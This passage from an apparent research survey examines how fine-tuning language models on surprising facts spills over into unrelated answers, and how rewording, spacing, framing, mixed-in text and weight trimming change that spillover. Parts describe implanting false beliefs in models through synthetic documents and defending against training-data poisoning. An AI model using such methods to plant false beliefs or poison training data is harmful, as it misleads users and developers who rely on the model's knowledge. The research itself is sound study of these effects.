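| Plain rewording | 16 words | "a fully ripened banana dominant hue is" |
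| Consequences | 50 words | "a ripe banana true hue being, in fact," |

Length could matter because the keyword makes up a larger part of a short text. If the training software averages the loss within each text, "vermilion" has about twice as much influence in the 16-word version as in the 32-word one. This would make plain rewording look less effective than it is. But the consequences version is the longest of the four, and that method also reduced priming less than stepping stones did. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though the consequences text also makes a different point, about textbooks and artists.

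A more serious problem is that the stepping-stone version also changes the phrase in which the keyword appears. In the original, the color of something "is vermilion", which is nearly the same form as test prompts like "The color of sand typically is". In the stepping-stone version, "vermilion" follows "more accurately described as", which is much less like the prompts. On the gradient account, the rewrite may reduce the overlap between the training text and the prompts, as well as how much training has to raise the keyword's probability. Plain rewording keeps "is vermilion", so it doesn't control for this change.

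The memorization result makes this explanation more plausible. If "vermilion" became as probable in the original sentence as it had before, the model learned the claim at least as well, so a smaller share of what it learned must have carried over to the test prompts. A change in phrasing could cause that, but a change in how surprising the text is might too, if more of what the model learns from surprising texts carries over.

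The rewrite also adds that the banana is red-orange "instead of its typical yellow hue", while the original never mentions yellow. This contrast presents the banana as an exception, which might make the model less likely to apply the new colour to other things. The added phrase also gives the model some training in predicting "yellow" in a sentence about bananas.

A misleading stepping stone would help separate these explanations. Researchers could describe the banana as "a deep blue-green color, more accurately described as vermilion". This keeps the length and structure of the real rewrite, including the mention of yellow, but "vermilion" should remain very surprising. If surprise causes priming, this version should cause much more of it than the red-orange one. If the two cause about the same amount, the phrasing was responsible. The researchers would have to check the probability of "vermilion"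 in both versions, because the phrase "more accurately described as" might make an unusual colour word more likely whatever comes before it.

The team rewrote only strong primers, to make their keywords less surprising. It would also help to do the reverse, taking texts that caused little priming and removing the clues that lead up to the keyword. Regression to the mean would affect this test too, by pushing the scores up, so it would also need a plain rewording for comparison. A random sample of texts would avoid the problem.

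Sun and colleagues regard the result as direct evidence that low keyword probability causes priming. It is stronger evidence than the correlation, because each rewrite starts from the same claim and keeps the same keyword, and the fall in priming appeared in three models. The experiment gives good reason to think that leading up to a surprising word reduces how far that word spreads, at least in PaLM 2. But the rewrites changed the wording around the keyword as well as its probability, so there is only moderate support for the narrower claim that surprise itself is the cause.

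### Whether the spillover moved to other words

In the stepping-stone version, much of the surprise moves from "vermilion" to "red-orange". The experiment is meant to support the theory that surprising words spill over into unrelated contexts. If that theory is right, the model might now describe sand and polluted water as "red" or "orange".

The published results can't confirm or rule it out, because the priming score tracks only the exact keyword. This is a small limitation for most of the team's experiments, but it affects the main result here because the method deliberately adds related words to the training text.

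The priming ratio could fall even as the model gives wrong answers more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original text raises the probability of "vermilion" after the sand prompt from 0.000001 to 0.001, a ratio of 1,000, and the rewrite raises it only to 0.00025, a ratio of 250. If the rewrite also raises "orange" from 0.001 to 0.01, that ratio is just 10, but the model now gives a wrong colour more often than it did after the original text, because the 0.009 added to "orange" exceeds the 0.00075 removed from "vermilion".

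Dividing the surprise could still reduce the total spillover. Suppose a rewrite splits 16.6 bits evenly, giving the keyword and one intermediate word each a probability of about 0.003. Both would be above the threshold of 0.001, so neither should spread much. The simple gradient theory, which has no threshold, also predicts a smaller effect on each word. With the 20 percent carry-over assumed earlier, the odds of each word would rise about fivefold after a test prompt, compared with 15.5-fold for a single word carrying all the surprise. But a fivefold rise in the odds of a common word like "orange" can produce more visible errors than a fifteenfold rise in the odds of a rare one.

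Colours may be the worst case, because a description of a colour usually names other colours. A text might lead up to "Tajikistan" with "a mountainous country in Central Asia", without naming another country that could answer a prompt about places. A lead-up to "haggis" might mention sausage, which could then spill over into prompts about food. The amount of displaced spillover could therefore differ between themes, and a median over all of them would hide the difference.

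Some spillover remained even for the keyword. At the median, PaLM 2 kept a quarter of the original priming score and the two smaller models kept about half. It is unknown whether total spillover fell. To find out, researchers could train on the original and the rewrite in separate runs and compare the probabilities of "red", "orange", "scarlet" and "vermilion" on the same prompts. They should add up the changes in probability, not the ratios.

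## Do repetition, spacing, framing and surrounding text change the spillover?

Stepping-stone rewriting changes the injected text. A developer can also keep the claim as written and change how often the model trains on it, what introduces it, or which other texts surround it. Researchers have tested all three but have seldom measured priming, so much of the evidence concerns related effects, such as whether a model starts to state a false claim as true.

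### Number of presentations and spacing

In the standard protocol, the injected text appears in every minibatch. To test whether the link between keyword probability and priming depends on such frequent exposure, Sun and colleagues also presented texts to PaLM 2 XS once every K minibatches during Alpaca fine-tuning, with K between 1 and 50. The injected text makes up one in eight training examples at K = 1 and one in 400 at K = 50. Across this range, lower keyword probability was still associated with more priming.

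In the four-keyword subset with K = 20, the pattern was already clear after three presentations, when the model had trained on at most 60 minibatches (480 examples).

Both findings are about the correlation between surprise and priming, not the amount of priming. If wider spacing cut every priming score by 90 percent, all the points on a logarithmic plot would move down by the same distance, and the correlation would be just as strong. The paper plots the scores but doesn't compare their size across spacings in the text. Spaced presentations may have caused as much priming as consecutive ones, or much less.

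The gradient account gives reasons to expect spacing either to reduce priming or to increase it. Training on ordinary text between presentations can make "vermilion" less probable in contexts where it doesn't belong, which would reduce priming. But the word may also become less probable in its own text during the gap, so the next presentation pushes its logit up harder. If its probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, the push is 0.5 instead of 0.1, or five times as strong.

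Researchers could test which effect is larger by keeping the number of presentations constant and comparing the median score at each spacing. A control run on ordinary text alone would matter even more here than in the standard protocol, because 20 presentations at K = 50 come with 7,980 ordinary texts instead of 140.

A model seems to need far more exposure before it treats a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on invented documents that all supported one false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Another language model wrote the documents, each about 500 tokens long, in the style of news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The trained model typically began to endorse the claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents.

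The comparison with three presentations is rough, because the models, texts and measures all differ, and a rise in a keyword's probability is much easier to produce than a confident false answer. Still, the comparison suggests that cutting repetition could remove the useful learning before it removes the priming, though neither study tracked both in one model.

### Claims marked as false

Outlandish contains 120 texts that present their claim as nonsense by attributing it to a friend's strange book or trip to a very strange planet. On that planet, for instance, spaghetti is a cuisine that inspires the use of ingredients like kangaroo.

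It is hard to tell how strongly these texts primed because, as with the scrambled texts, Sun and colleagues chart the category's averages but give no values and draw no conclusion. At least one may have been a strong primer, since the team used the vermilion banana text to illustrate stepping-stone rewriting, which they applied only to the strongest primers.

Even exact figures for the category wouldn't isolate the effect of the framing, because no category states the same weird facts plainly. The most similar texts also use a frame, putting "In this strange land" before the weird fact. A direct test would train one model on the banana claim alone and another on the claim preceded by the mention of the friend's book. The researchers would have to check the keyword's probability in both versions, since a model may assign an odd word a higher probability after text that announces nonsense.

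Slocum and colleagues made this kind of comparison for belief. They sorted 24 false claims by plausibility, from recent events the model could not know about to "egregious" falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They put a warning at the top of every training document. One version described the document as synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false, and a longer one also listed which parts were false.

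The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. (The percentages appear only in charts.) A more conspicuous warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Yet when the researchers asked models directly whether the marked documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized them as false. Belief also stayed about the same when the researchers replaced invented experts and institutions with famous ones or removed them.

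The warnings may have done so little because training on a document that gives the baking temperature as 450°F makes that number more probable, with or without a warning at the top. The model could learn to give the number only after a warning, but nothing in the marked documents penalizes it for giving the number elsewhere too. By the same reasoning, a note that the book is nonsense may not stop the model from describing sand as "vermilion". Nobody has confirmed this, because the tests with warnings measured belief in the claim and not its effect on unrelated answers.

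One kind of framing did stop the model from believing the claims. The researchers replaced the documents with chats that each began with an instruction saying the facts were false but the model must pretend they were true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it did not endorse even the plausible claims. Putting an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents completely blocked belief in the egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others.

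Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, separate from how it normally answers. The instruction may make the training context so distinctive that little of the gradient update carries over to ordinary questions. If so, the instruction might also reduce priming, but it would keep the model from using a true fact in ordinary answers. Facts are usually taught so that the model can use them there.

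Framing can also create spillover, because the words that introduce a claim can become a cue for it. The invented documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. After training, the model often mentioned the implanted claim when asked whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs.

### Ordinary text in the mix

Training on thousands of documents about one subject can cause a form of spillover that involves a whole topic rather than a single keyword, where the model brings up the subject where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. When they asked it what to consider in choosing a career in health-care policy, the model mentioned Relyvrio.

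In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for the same tendency inside the model. They compared its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, before and after training on a narrow topic. They averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions across 10,000 unrelated web texts. When they translated this average difference into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 words were about the training topic, depending on the model and the kind of training. Adding the difference to the activations while the model was writing made its answers resemble the training documents.

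To check whether this trace affected predictions, they removed it. If $\delta$ is the average difference, the corrected activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h_{\text{after}} - \frac{\delta \, \delta^{\top}}{\lVert \delta \rVert^2} \, (h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}})$$

The correction restores the original model's value along the direction of $\delta$ and leaves everything else as it was after training. In two of the three small models tested, it made predictions worse on the training documents but better on ordinary text, so the trace had helped the model with its narrow topic but hurt predictions elsewhere. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the effect on ordinary text was too similar to that of removing random directions to interpret.

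The researchers then tried to reduce the trace by mixing in unrelated text. They kept 40,000 documents about a false claim and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web documents. The table gives the results, averaged over several claims. "Baseline" is the level without training on the claim.

| Model | Trace with 4,000 ordinary documents | Trace with 80,000 ordinary documents | Belief in the false claim as ordinary text increases |
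|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | At baseline | Near baseline | Weaker |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Clearly reduced | Near baseline in generated text, but some topic words remain | Slightly weaker |
| Gemma 3 1B | Clearly reduced | Near baseline in generated text | Slightly weaker |

Mixing in even one ordinary document for every ten on the topic greatly reduced the trace. With equal numbers of both, an AI agent trying to identify the training topic from the trace never averaged more than 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 meant naming the broad topic. The agent scored at least 2 for 91 percent of all the models in the study, most of which were trained without such mixing. Using fewer documents about the claim also reduced the trace, but again weakened belief.

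This trade-off may be avoidable, at least in larger models. Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of web documents when training their model with 70 billion weights, and off-topic mentions fell with little reduction in belief. Mentions fell further when they also put a short, fixed tag at the start of each invented document and excluded the tag from the loss. Many of these documents raise the false claim early on, so a model can lower its loss by becoming more likely to mention the claim in any context. The tag lets it learn to do this mainly when the tag is present. The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

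The team also tried using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalize changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text. In a small Qwen 3 model, a very large penalty reduced off-topic mentions but worked less well than the tag. Cutting the number of invented documents from 40,000 to 8,000 also strongly reduced mentions, but it weakened the model's belief.

These results don't carry over directly to the vermilion experiments, where ordinary text made up seven eighths of every minibatch. With the widest spacing, there were 399 ordinary texts for each injected one, far more than the two-to-one ratio that nearly removed the trace, but surprising keywords still caused more priming than unsurprising ones.

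The difference may lie in what each test detects. The trace shows up on random web text, and almost any ordinary document trains the model not to raise cake baking at random. The priming score depends on prompts about colours, and only a few ordinary documents would correct the model's responses to those. The score can also reflect changes too small to affect what the model writes. If this is right, ordinary sentences about the colours of familiar things should reduce the priming from "vermilion" more than the same amount of text about other subjects. Sun's team could test this by replacing only the seven ordinary texts in each minibatch.

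### Many wordings of one fact

A developer can also replace identical copies of a text with different wordings of the same fact. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026), discussed earlier, compared the two approaches in Qwen3 models with four and eight billion weights. One invented fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10°C. The models trained either on the statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact, and contrasts with the usual rule.

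The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer needed only to state the melting rule to pass lenient grading, but had to conclude that the vessel would melt to pass strict grading. After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state the fact without applying it. The gap was only 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples.

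Extending repetition from 24 to 192 training steps didn't close the gap or consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact. Training for the same 192 steps on 24 differently worded prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the models didn't need worked examples of the fact's consequences.

The type of variety also matters. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a set of capitals. One copy saw the set in five forms, including questions and commands, and the other saw it only as statements. The researchers then trained both copies on a different set of 1,000 invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both copies could complete that sentence almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of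 X:", the copy trained on five forms gave the right city 97.7 percent of the time, and the other copy never did.

When 5 percent of the facts also appeared in other request forms, accuracy on the list prompt for the remaining facts was 38.1 percent, compared with 0.3 percent when the extra versions were only paraphrased statements. In a related experiment with a model trained only on statements, changing the ending of the list prompt from a colon to "is" raised accuracy from 0.2 to 81.4 percent. Sensitivity to the prompt's ending could also affect priming, because many of the colour prompts end in "is", as does the claim about the banana.

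Slocum and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety in larger training sets. They kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions about the claim but greatly improved how well the model used the claim in indirectly related tasks. Variety also mattered more for claims that were hard to believe. With the amount of training held constant, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000 had no clear effect on belief in plausible claims but cut belief in one egregious claim from 80 to 50 percent.

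It is unclear whether teaching a model to use a fact more widely also makes the fact spread more where it doesn't belong, because none of these studies measured both while comparing varied with repeated wording. Some results suggest that the two rise together. Sun's team found that the texts that caused the most priming also generalized best to rewordings. Their 2024 study taught its five facts in many different wordings and still found priming, so variety alone doesn't prevent it.

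O'Neill and colleagues report a result closer to the opposite. They taught models twenty facts in a row by repeating a statement of each one, then examined the early facts on which a model failed every question. Of 327 wrong answers about these facts, 225 (68.8 percent) contained material from a fact the model had learned later. These answers put a new fact where it doesn't belong, much like calling sand vermilion. When models learned from varied examples instead, only three cases failed so completely, and the models answered 46 percent of questions about earlier facts correctly, compared with 1 percent after repeated statements.

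But this isn't a fair comparison of spillover, because the researchers didn't report how often later facts intruded in the models trained on varied examples. Those models still got more than half of the questions wrong. Variety also didn't prevent wider damage. After the models learned twenty facts from varied examples, their average score on an unrelated set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent. Training on repeated statements changed the weights more in total over the same number of steps, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

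A small extension of the vermilion experiment would answer the question more directly. Researchers would train one model on 20 copies of the hurricane text and another on 20 different wordings of it, then ask each model for a paint for a joyful scene and for the colour of sand. Varied wording would be clearly better only if it improved the answer about paint without making the answer about sand worse.

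### The fact in the prompt

A developer can put a new fact in the prompt instead of changing the weights. Sun and colleagues compared this with training by placing each of the 1,320 Outlandish texts in a prompt for PaLM 2 XS and measuring the keyword's probability after the usual thematic prefixes. Surprise and priming were much less closely linked than after training, though the wording of the prompt may partly explain the difference.

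The prompt began with "Here is a very strange new story that I learned is true." The injected text came next, followed by "Accepting that this story is true, numerous strange consequences can be drawn. For instance:" and then a test prompt, such as the one about sand.

In that position, "vermilion" is a reasonable continuation because it follows a request for strange consequences of a story about vermilion. The request is the same whether the story is a dull fact about teachers or a fantasy about haggis, so it could raise every keyword's probability and hide differences between the texts. A weaker link also doesn't mean less priming, and the paper doesn't report whether the keywords became more or less probable overall than they did after training. A better comparison would follow the injected text with a line break and an unrelated question.

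Even with a better prompt, the keyword's original improbability may matter less, because a model that reads the keyword in its prompt can copy it without any change to its weights.

Putting a fact in the prompt may still be the better choice if the model needs it only occasionally. In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, the original model answered 4 percent of the questions correctly under lenient grading, and 91 percent when the fact was in its prompt. Any priming also ends once the fact is no longer in the prompt. The drawback is that the model is more easily argued out of the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that models given a false claim in the prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when another model argued against it, while models trained on documents usually kept to it.

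## Can part of the weight update be discarded to keep the fact without the spillover?

A developer can also leave the training text unchanged and undo part of the weight update. Sun and colleagues tried this with a method they call "ignore-topk", which discards the largest weight changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2, it reduced priming more than stepping-stone rewriting did. But this result seems to conflict with the team's 2024 study, in which discarding the largest changes erased the fact.

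### How trimming works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the weights.
2. Train for 20 steps, with the injected text in every minibatch.
3. Subtract the saved weights from the new ones to find how much each weight changed.
4. In each group of weights, return the 8 percent that changed most to their saved values, and leave the others as they are.

For a group of weights $\theta_i$, this gives

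$$\theta_i^{\text{trimmed}} = \theta_i^{\text{before}} + M_i \odot \left(\theta_i^{\text{after}} - \theta_i^{\text{before}}\right)$$

The mask $M_i$ is 0 for the largest 8 percent of changes and 1 for the rest, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In a group of 25 weights, trimming resets two weights and keeps the changes to the other 23. "Largest" presumably refers to absolute value, though the appendix doesn't specify this. The published formula prints the symbol for the memorization score in place of the mask.

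The paper calls the method gradient pruning, but it prunes the total weight change over 20 steps, not single gradients. The difference matters because Adam evens out step sizes. With a learning rate of 0.00005, a weight usually moves by at most about that amount per step, so it can move by roughly 0.001 in 20 steps only if nearly every step goes the same way. The largest changes are therefore mostly in weights that training kept pushing in one direction. The injected text probably causes many of these changes, because it is the only text that appears in every minibatch.

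### How the team found it, and how well it worked

Sun's team started from TIES-Merging, a method for combining fine-tuned models, in which the largest 10 percent of weight changes were enough to preserve performance on a task. When they kept only the largest 15 percent of changes in PaLM 2, both memorization and priming survived. When they instead kept only the next 15 percent, or the 15 percent after that, priming fell. They hadn't expected this, and it led them to discard the largest changes and keep the rest.

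Discarding the largest 4 percent of the weight update only mildly reduced priming, so the researchers chose 8 percent and used it for every model. The median priming score fell by 96 percent in PaLM 2, about 70 percent in Gemma-2b and about 50 percent in Llama-7b, where stepping-stone rewriting had worked about as well. The researchers chose the cut-off using PaLM 2, so a different one might work better in the other two models.

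Regression to the mean is less of a concern here than in the rewriting experiment, because the team didn't select the strongest primers. However, the Gemma and Llama results and the comparison of 4 and 8 percent cover only the four-keyword subset.

Trimming did not make the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text. This test is fairly easy to pass, because trimming moves the weights back towards their original values. A harder test would check whether the model still learned from the 140 Alpaca examples in the same run, since trimming also discards part of the update from those examples. Sun and colleagues write that trimming didn't harm learning of the main task, but the only general test they describe is the one on Wikipedia.

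### The earlier experiment that erased the fact

In the 2024 study of five facts, Sun and colleagues separated the weight changes caused by a fact from those caused by Alpaca. When they reset the 20 percent of weights that the fact had changed most, PaLM-8B could no longer predict the keywords. When they reset the 90 percent that the fact had changed least, the model retained the fact. They concluded that the memory depends on a small share of the weights.

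They then used this finding as a defence against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful or false texts in the training data. During Alpaca fine-tuning, they inserted a false fact at regular intervals, from about every 25 steps to every 800. Every 500 steps, they kept only the largest 15 percent of the combined weight changes, and at the end they applied the same cut to the total change over the run. Recall of the fact dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero, with little effect on the main task.

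The table compares the experiments. The second column is my calculation of how much of the update remains, measured by the sum of squared changes and assuming the changes follow a bell curve. A dash means the paper's text gives no result.

| Changes kept | Share of the update kept | Recall | Priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025, PaLM 2** | | | |
| Largest 15% | 56% | Kept | Kept |
| Next 15% | 23% | — | Reduced |
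| The 15% after that | 12% | — | Reduced |
| All but the largest 4% | 76% | — | Mildly reduced |
| All but the largest 8% | 62% | Largely kept | Down 96% |
| **2024, PaLM-8B, the fact's own changes** | | | |
| Largest 10% | 44% | Kept | — |
| All but the largest 20% | 35% | Erased | — |
| **2024, PaLM-8B, combined changes** | | | |
| Largest 15%, every 500 steps | 56% | Nearly erased | — |

The different cut-offs alone may explain why discarding 8 percent preserved the fact and discarding 20 percent erased it. Excluding the combined changes, recall survived when at least 44 percent of the update remained and failed when only 35 percent did. Recall may simply require enough of the update, which more than one part of it can provide.

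Keeping only the largest 15 percent of changes preserved the fact in 2025 but nearly erased it in 2024. The likely reason is that the fact appeared in a larger share of the training texts in 2025. In 2024, 500 steps covered 1,000 texts, of which at most about 20 contained the fact. The other texts probably caused most of the largest changes, which would put most of the fact's changes among the 85 percent that the team reset. In the 2025 runs, the injected text made up 20 of 160 texts, so many more of its changes would have ranked among the largest.

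If this is right, ignore-top-k trimming may work only when the injected text accounts for much of the update. With one injected text among 400, the largest 8 percent of changes would come mainly from ordinary text, and trimming might remove useful learning while leaving the priming in place. Sun's team could test this by applying the trimming to the models from their spacing experiments.

The measures of recall also differ. The 2024 test required the keyword to be the model's most probable next token, while the 2025 memorization score can be very high even when another word is more probable. The same trimmed model could therefore fail the 2024 test and do well on the 2025 one.

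### Does trimming target priming or just weaken the update?

A large fall in priming with little loss of memorization doesn't prove the two depend on different weights. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" to 0.999 in the hurricane text and 0.01 after the sand prompt, and trimming then lowers its logit by 3.2 in both contexts. The probability in the hurricane text falls only to 0.976, because it started near 1, but the probability after the sand prompt falls about 25-fold, to 0.0004. Memorization would look intact and priming would fall sharply, even though trimming changed the logit equally in both contexts. In that case, stopping training a little earlier might have worked just as well.

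Two of the team's results count against this explanation. By the bell-curve estimate, keeping the largest 15 percent of changes leaves slightly less of the update than discarding the largest 8 percent, yet priming remained after the first cut and not after the second. This suggests that priming depends on which changes are kept, as well as on how much of the update is left. The estimate could be wrong, though, because a few very large changes would put more of the update in the top 8 percent than it assumes.

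The comparison of 4 and 8 percent doesn't depend on the bell curve. Every change in the top 4 percent is at least as large as any in the next 4 percent. If only the size of the changes mattered, and their effects on the logit added up, discarding the top 4 percent should have at least half the effect of discarding the top 8 percent. On a logarithmic scale, half of a 25-fold cut is a fivefold cut, or 80 percent, which most people wouldn't call mild. So either the changes ranked between 4 and 8 percent are especially important for priming, or the effects of separate changes don't add up.

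The paper does not report two useful controls. One is a direct test that shrinks all the weight changes by the same factor until the keyword's probability in its own text matches that of the trimmed model. If the trimmed model still primed less, the largest changes would have a special role in priming. The other control resets a random 8 percent of the weights.

Even if trimming does target priming, it might also remove useful generalization, which the memorization score doesn't measure. The team don't report whether trimmed models can apply a fact to new questions.

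### The comparison with gradient clipping

Sun and colleagues suggest that trimming may have "a deep connection" to clipping in differential privacy, and leave the idea for future work. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. During training, the software usually clips each example's gradient $g$ to a maximum length $c$, then adds random noise:

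$$g_{\text{clipped}} = g \times \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

Clipping and trimming both restrict large updates. Clipping shortens the whole gradient of one example, without changing its direction, before combining it with the others. Trimming acts after 20 steps on a mixture of all the texts. It changes the direction of the update by resetting only some weights, and it provides no privacy guarantee.

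Clipping might reduce priming by limiting the influence of the injected text within each minibatch. But it might only slow the learning, so the model would need more presentations to memorize the text and would end up with the same amount of priming. Clipping also wouldn't affect the most surprising keywords much more than other improbable ones, because a single step pushes them all almost equally. Researchers could find out whether clipping helps by training with and without it until the keyword is equally probable in its own text, then comparing the priming scores.

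### Later ways of limiting the update

No other team appears to have published a replication of ignore-top-k trimming. Later studies limit weight changes to stop a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, but they don't measure priming.

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) describe the closest method, which also edits the weights after training. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which raised its accuracy on that task from 0.82 to 0.89 but lowered its average score on four general tests from 0.62 to 0.14. Keeping only the largest 10 percent of the weight changes preserved the new skill, but the forgetting remained serious. This resembles the DeepMind result, in which keeping the largest 15 percent preserved both memorization and priming.

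They then ranked each change $\Delta W$ by a score that also depends on the original weight $W$, and kept the changes with the highest scores:

$$S = |\Delta W| - \overline{|W|} \, \frac{|\Delta W|}{|W|} = |\Delta W| \left(1 - \frac{\overline{|W|}}{|W|}\right)$$

Here $\overline{|W|}$ is the average size of the original weights in the same matrix. As the second form shows, the score is negative whenever the original weight was smaller than average, so the method favours changes to weights that were already large. With this rule, the model scored 0.90 on the new task and 0.62 on the general tests, so it kept the skill without the forgetting. The same rule would be easy to try on models trained on Outlandish texts.

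*Pay Attention to Small Weights* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and trains only the small weights. In a toy network, this moved the weights an average distance of 0.042 from their starting point, compared with 0.097 when the researchers trained the weights with the largest gradients. A shorter distance doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting or less priming, so the experiment doesn't show which approach would reduce spillover more.

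Other researchers choose where to store a fact before they train on it. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses models with memory layers, which contain many separate slots. It ranks the slots with a method borrowed from document search and updates only those that the new text uses heavily and other text seldom uses. On factual questions, this balanced learning and forgetting better than training all the weights or using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), added memory layers to ordinary open models and again found that scores on other tests fell less than with conventional fine-tuning.

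This approach might suit the vermilion problem. If priming spreads through a general signal that a colour comes next, many ordinary texts would use the slots involved, so the ranking would tend to exclude those slots from the update.

Separating the updates for different facts has been less successful. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each new LoRA update towards being perpendicular to the earlier ones. The updates hardly overlapped even without the penalty, so it had little to remove. It reduced the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1. After twenty facts, the model correctly answered 46.7 percent of the questions that required using earlier facts, compared with 44.4 percent without the penalty, a difference too small to establish a benefit.

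To trim more selectively, researchers would first need to find where priming is stored. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a suitable test, which restores one type of weight at a time to its value before fine-tuning. The paper applies it to a shift in how a small model represented old facts after learning new ones. Restoring the value and output weights of the attention layers, which determine what information passes from one word to another, removed 84 percent of the shift. Restoring the query and key weights, which determine which words the information comes from, removed only 11 percent. If the same test showed that priming in a model trained on the hurricane text was concentrated in one type of weight, researchers could trim only the update to those weights.

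## Do models taught many new facts at once show the same spillover?

Sun and colleagues usually trained a model on one injected text at a time, and in their one test with pairs of facts, the paired facts did not interfere with each other. Developers who update a model normally add hundreds or thousands of facts at once. Studies of such training find clear spillover, but most of them measure it by counting the questions a model no longer answers correctly. These new errors are evidence of priming only when the wrong answer is a word from the new facts. In the one study here that counted such cases, they made up less than a quarter of the new errors.

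### Losing known facts while learning new ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested which facts a PaLM 2 model could already recall by asking it short factual questions, each with ten different sets of examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the model's most probable answers or random samples was right. They then built training sets of equal size from these questions and answers, with different shares of unknown facts. They fine-tuned the model on each set and tested it on other questions.

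The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy was highest when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and then it fell. With a training set that was half unknown, accuracy dropped from 43.0 percent at its best point to 38.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. A simple equation fitted the results of all the runs well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \, \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \, \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

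$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training facts the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. When half the set is unknown, the predicted drop from learning all of that half is about 4.2 points, which matches the observed drop. On seven kinds of question that did not appear in training, the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0 instead of −8.3, so the damage was smaller but still present.

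Training on facts the model partly knew reduced its accuracy on other facts less than training on unknown facts did. The team trained separate models on facts of each kind and tested them on facts the original model always got right. When the training facts were also ones it always got right, accuracy fell only from 98.7 percent at its best point in training to 98.4 percent at the end. With facts it got right only in occasional random samples, accuracy fell from 95.0 to 73.5 percent, and with unknown facts it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent. This resembles the link between low keyword probability and priming, although a category such as "unknown" is a much coarser measure than a probability.

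Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training on unknown facts teaches a model to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. When they replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know", the model answered fewer than 60 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on the ones it answered stayed at 61.8 percent to the end of training. If so, the model learns a general habit of guessing, which is different from the spread of a particular word.

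### Damage within a type of fact and beyond it

It is hard to know which real facts were in a model's training data, so *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* uses 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the facts about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining on short biographies. Half of these people supplied known facts for fine-tuning, and the other half supplied the test questions. The remaining 1,000 people were new to the model.

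The baseline model trained only on questions about known people. In each of four other runs, the researchers replaced one type of fact with facts about new people and left the other three types unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about the test people and about real facts from Wikidata, a public database.

| Type replaced with new facts | Birth year | Death year | Subject | University | Real facts |
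|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| Subject | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the replaced type fell by more than half, an average of 29 points. On the other three types it fell by only 1.5 points, probably because the training still included known facts of those types. The training did not include the real facts, and accuracy on them fell by 2.0 to 5.6 points from a low starting level. Priming is similarly stronger within a theme than outside it.

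Larger models also lost accuracy. A model with 8 billion weights lost 81 percent of its accuracy on the replaced type, and one with 32 billion lost 74 percent. Both lost 2 to 3 percent on the other types and about 10 to 13 percent on the real facts.

The researchers also varied the share of new facts within one type from 5 to 100 percent. When they kept the remaining known facts in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once new facts dominated. When they removed the known facts of that type, accuracy fell severely even with a few new ones. They concluded that a type made up entirely of new facts does more damage than a larger number of new facts mixed with known ones.

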